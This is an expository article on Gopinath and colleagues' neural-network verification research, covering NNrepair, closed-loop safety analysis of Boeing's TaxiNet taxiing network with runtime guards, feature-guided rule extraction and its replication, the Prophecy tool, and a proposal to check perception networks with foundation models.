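After 2019, Gopinath and her colleagues looked for uses for the rules they could extract from networks, such as repairing a network or rejecting camera images that might mislead an aircraft. Solvers could prove little about the larger networks in this work, so the group came to rely more on measured error rates.

### Repairing a network

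In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) applied the solver-based repair from Gopinath's dissertation to neural networks, where the suspect parts are weights. The correct label specifies what the last layer should output, but not what the neurons of an inner layer should output. For inner layers, the group used activation patterns common among correctly classified inputs as the specification.

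The example in the NNrepair paper is a network with two layers of two ReLU neurons. It puts the input (1.5, 2) in class 1 instead of class 0. On inputs that it correctly puts in class 0, the first neuron of the second layer is off and the second is on. For this input both are on, so the first neuron is probably at fault. NNrepair selects the weights that contribute more to this neuron on failing inputs than on passing ones. The solver then looks for small changes to them that turn the neuron off for the failing input without changing the activation patterns of the passing inputs. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 is enough.

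NNrepair builds a separate "expert" network for each class and combines them, because repairing every class at once would be too hard for the solver. It raised the accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data, where an attacker had tampered with the training images, and by 10.40 points on adversarial examples. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.20 points. The method probably suits a network with a specific defect better than one that is inaccurate overall.

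### TaxiNet and the taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the center line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller uses these estimates to steer, which changes the next image. A single wrong estimate may do no harm, so it is more important to know how often errors add up to a failure of the whole system.

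In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of TaxiNet's measured errors, because nobody can write equations for everything a camera might see in every kind of weather. They divided the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 meters wide, and the heading into left, straight and right. Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images from Boeing. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading roughly straight, TaxiNet estimated the heading as straight in 4,748, left in 2,139 and right in 148.

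These shares (67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%) become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. At each step the model draws a random estimate from the table, the controller selects a turn, and simple rules move the aircraft. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway, by straying more than 8 meters from the center line, or points more than 35 degrees away from that line.

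The published probabilities show how a failure can develop. An aircraft on the center line and heading straight has a 27% chance of turning right unnecessarily, mainly because TaxiNet often misclassifies a straight heading as left. The turn puts the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. If TaxiNet then misclassifies this heading as left, the controller turns the aircraft further right, past the 35-degree limit. The chance of this second wrong turn is about 3.7%, so the probability of failing this way within two moves is about 1%.

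The group then added a runtime guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used 5,554 other images to learn rules that predict an error of more than 1 meter or 5 degrees. One rule, with eight conditions on neuron values, matched 755 of these images, and TaxiNet made such an error on every one. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts.

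The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, TaxiNet's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. These gains cut the probability of the two-move failure from about 1% to 0.4%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also found that the guard made both kinds of failure less likely over longer runs. They put the chance of aborting at around one in a million. However, their model treats each new image as independent of the others, and images taken moments apart in bad light would probably fail together.

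PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps. Accounting for the uncertainty in the probabilities was much harder, and some of them were based on few images. For example, only 398 images showed the aircraft near the left edge of the taxiway, where a mistake is most dangerous, and TaxiNet placed it in the center band in 38% of them. A second program, FACT, calculates confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but it could not handle more than four steps in two hours, even after the group left out errors that never occurred in the data.

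### Bright and dark taxiways

The 2023 analysis assumed that conditions stay the same. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues, again including Gopinath, divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and made a separate error table for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

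They then calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps, with the light either staying the same or changing halfway. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the center line and heading straight, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
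| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images, as in 2023 | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in good light tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark. An engineer who saw only the 30.7% figure would not know that most of the risk comes from poor light.

The method also scales better to long journeys. It calculates the effect of a stretch of 20 bright or 20 dark steps once, as a matrix of probabilities, then multiplies the matrices for any sequence of bright and dark stretches. Preparing the TaxiNet matrices took about 80 seconds. Without this shortcut, PRISM took about eight minutes for 64 bright stretches in a row.

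If nobody knows in what order the conditions will come, the method gives an upper bound on the probability of failure:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Here k is the number of stretches and ε is the highest chance of failure in any one of them. The bound holds only if the aircraft's likely position meets a condition at the start and still meets it after each stretch without a failure. For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues proved the bound with ε = 0.306. The chance of failure is therefore at most 52% over two stretches and 84% over five, which is too high to be reassuring. They advise taking the high failure probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the model of the aircraft is so coarse. The comparison between light and dark is more informative than any single figure.

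### Rules about what people can see

A guard rule predicts an error without explaining it. In 2023 Gopinath and five co-authors, including Huafeng Yu of Boeing, published feature-guided analysis, a method that learns rules about things a person can see in an image, such as a shadow on the taxiway or a pedestrian. People label these features in a set of images, and a decision tree learns which neuron values go with each one. Gopinath and colleagues argue that such rules can connect a network to its requirements, which also refer to things like pedestrians.

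The group measured each rule's precision, the share of images matching the rule that have the feature, and its recall, the share of images with the feature that match the rule. It tried the method on 450 TaxiNet images with 12 features, and on 4,000 street images with eight features, using the object detector YOLOv4-Tiny. The results were uneven. The TaxiNet rule for shadows had 100% precision and 69.2% recall, but the rule for an aircraft on the center line had only 13.5% precision.

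Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), at McMaster University and the University of Bergamo, then tested the method independently in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. They could not repeat the original experiments, because Boeing owns the TaxiNet data and the original group had not released its code or its retrained YOLOv4-Tiny. They wrote their own version, adapted from Prophecy, and tested it on new data, MNIST digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma, so the original figures remain unchecked by their study.

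*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, lists the averages side by side. The first two rows are the original group's results, and the third is from the replication.

| Network | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 76.64% | 61.88% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 74.25% | 32.13% |
| MNIST classifier | 99.63% | 60.3% |

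Precision stayed above 99% on all three MNIST classifiers, but the task was easier than TaxiNet's. Most of the MNIST features were single digits, which the networks already output, whereas TaxiNet has no output for shadows or skid marks. There were also far more images to learn from. Recall depended heavily on the network, averaging between 60% and 82%.

The replication also left out inputs that the network had misclassified, at most 4% of the MNIST images. These are the most interesting cases for safety. The 2026 study included them, and the averages hardly changed (99.72% precision and 59.55% recall), so leaving them out probably didn't inflate the method's results.

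The main aim of the 2026 study was to raise recall by combining rules. Rules from the same decision tree never match the same image, so their recalls add up. With up to ten rules per feature instead of one, MNIST recall rose by 25.76 percentage points to 85.31%, and precision fell by 0.89 points. But the combined rules are harder to read. A single rule had about 20 conditions on average, and a combination of ten had nearly 200, which an engineer would struggle to treat as an explanation.

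### Prophecy as a released tool

Early users of Prophecy had to edit its code for each new kind of rule and run the solver separately. The version that Gopinath and colleagues released in 2025 has separate commands for extracting rules, proving them and monitoring a network in use. Its rules can also set thresholds on neuron values, such as "above 0.7", instead of only recording whether neurons are on or off.

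They demonstrated the proofs on a small MNIST classifier, where the solver, Marabou, proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. This was an easy case because the rule's conditions apply to the last layer, whose ten neurons hold the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires a score above 2,202.6 for 5 and at most 1,778.3 for eight of the other nine digits, so Marabou only had to rule out 9.

A rule for the digit 2 that used the on/off states of neurons one layer earlier was much harder to verify. After 20 minutes, Marabou had proved that inputs matching the rule could not be mistaken for any digit from 4 to 9, but had timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

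Both proofs cover only inputs whose pixel and neuron values stay within the ranges seen in the training images that match the rule. If a proof fails, Prophecy tries smaller regions, down to a single known image if necessary. A proof for a single image always succeeds, but it doesn't cover any other image.

The monitoring command labels each of the network's answers correct, incorrect or uncertain by a majority vote of the rules at different layers. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024), which Gopinath and Păsăreanu co-wrote, compared this use of their tool, Prophecy, with SelfChecker and DeepInfer. DeepInfer generally performed best, although the team had to modify it for images. Prophecy was the only one of the three that handled both images and tables of data without changes. The team also had trouble reproducing the published results of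 SelfChecker and DeepInfer, even on those tools' own data, and concluded that the field needs much more work before such checks are sound enough for safety-critical systems.

The last experiment in the 2025 paper applied Prophecy to CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and text together. CLIP can score how well a caption fits an image, so it can sort pictures of cars and trucks without special training. It sorted 98.12% of 5,173 such pictures correctly. Gopinath and colleagues took 400 pictures it got right and 97 it got wrong, recorded 263,168 neuron values for each, and looked for rules that separate the two groups.

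The rules were always right on the training images. On the test images, the main rule for errors flagged 11 images, of which 4 were real errors (36.36% precision), so it caught 4 of the 49 errors (8.16% recall). Flagging images at random would have given a precision of about 33%. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 66.99%, which was also no better than chance, because about 67% of the answers on the test images were correct.

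These figures give little support for Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules "show potential". There were hundreds of times more neuron values than training images, so a decision tree could easily find conditions that fit by chance. The experiment does show that Prophecy can process a model of this size quickly, since it extracted the rules in 81 seconds. A larger set of CLIP's errors would make a fairer test.

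### Using AI to check AI

Gopinath's fullest published statement on assurance is *Fighting AI with AI*, written jointly with Mavridou and a third author. They propose using foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of data, to connect requirements written in English to the pixels that an opaque network receives. For certification, they expect DO-178C to remain mandatory for an aircraft's conventional software, and they expect new guidance from the standards group SAE G-34 to cover the parts that learn.

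In their proposal, REACT would use a language model to turn requirements into formulas, and SemaLens would use a vision-language model to check images against them. The paper's example is a NASA rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. An English sentence like this can be read in several ways, so REACT would list the possible readings in a restricted form of English. It would then show the engineer concrete situations in which the readings differ, and she would accept or reject each situation until only one reading remained. FRET, the group's existing tool, would translate that reading into a formula. REACT would also look for conflicts between requirements and generate test cases.

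SemaLens would then check the formula against the rover's video. For each frame, CLIP scores how well the image matches captions for being on the path and for meeting the cone. A condition counts as true if its score is above 0.4, and a monitor checks the sequence of results to determine whether the rover has met the requirement. Other parts of SemaLens would generate unusual test images, measure which conditions a set of images covers, and help explain a network's mistakes.

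Mavridou and colleagues call this a "research idea paper". They work through the rover example but report no evaluation, so it is not known how often either component would be right.

The checking model can also be wrong. The paper warns that a language model may misunderstand the details of a specialized field, so it calls for a person to confirm each requirement. But that person can only choose among the listed interpretations, and the right one may be missing.

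Human validation is also less useful for SemaLens, because nobody can confirm CLIP's judgment of every frame while the rover is moving. If CLIP mistook another orange object for the cone, the monitor could report success before the rover reached the cone. The SemaLens paper acknowledges that vision-language models still struggle with complex spatial relationships. A second model is most useful as a check if it fails on different images from the first, but bad light, which caused most of TaxiNet's problems, could easily mislead both.
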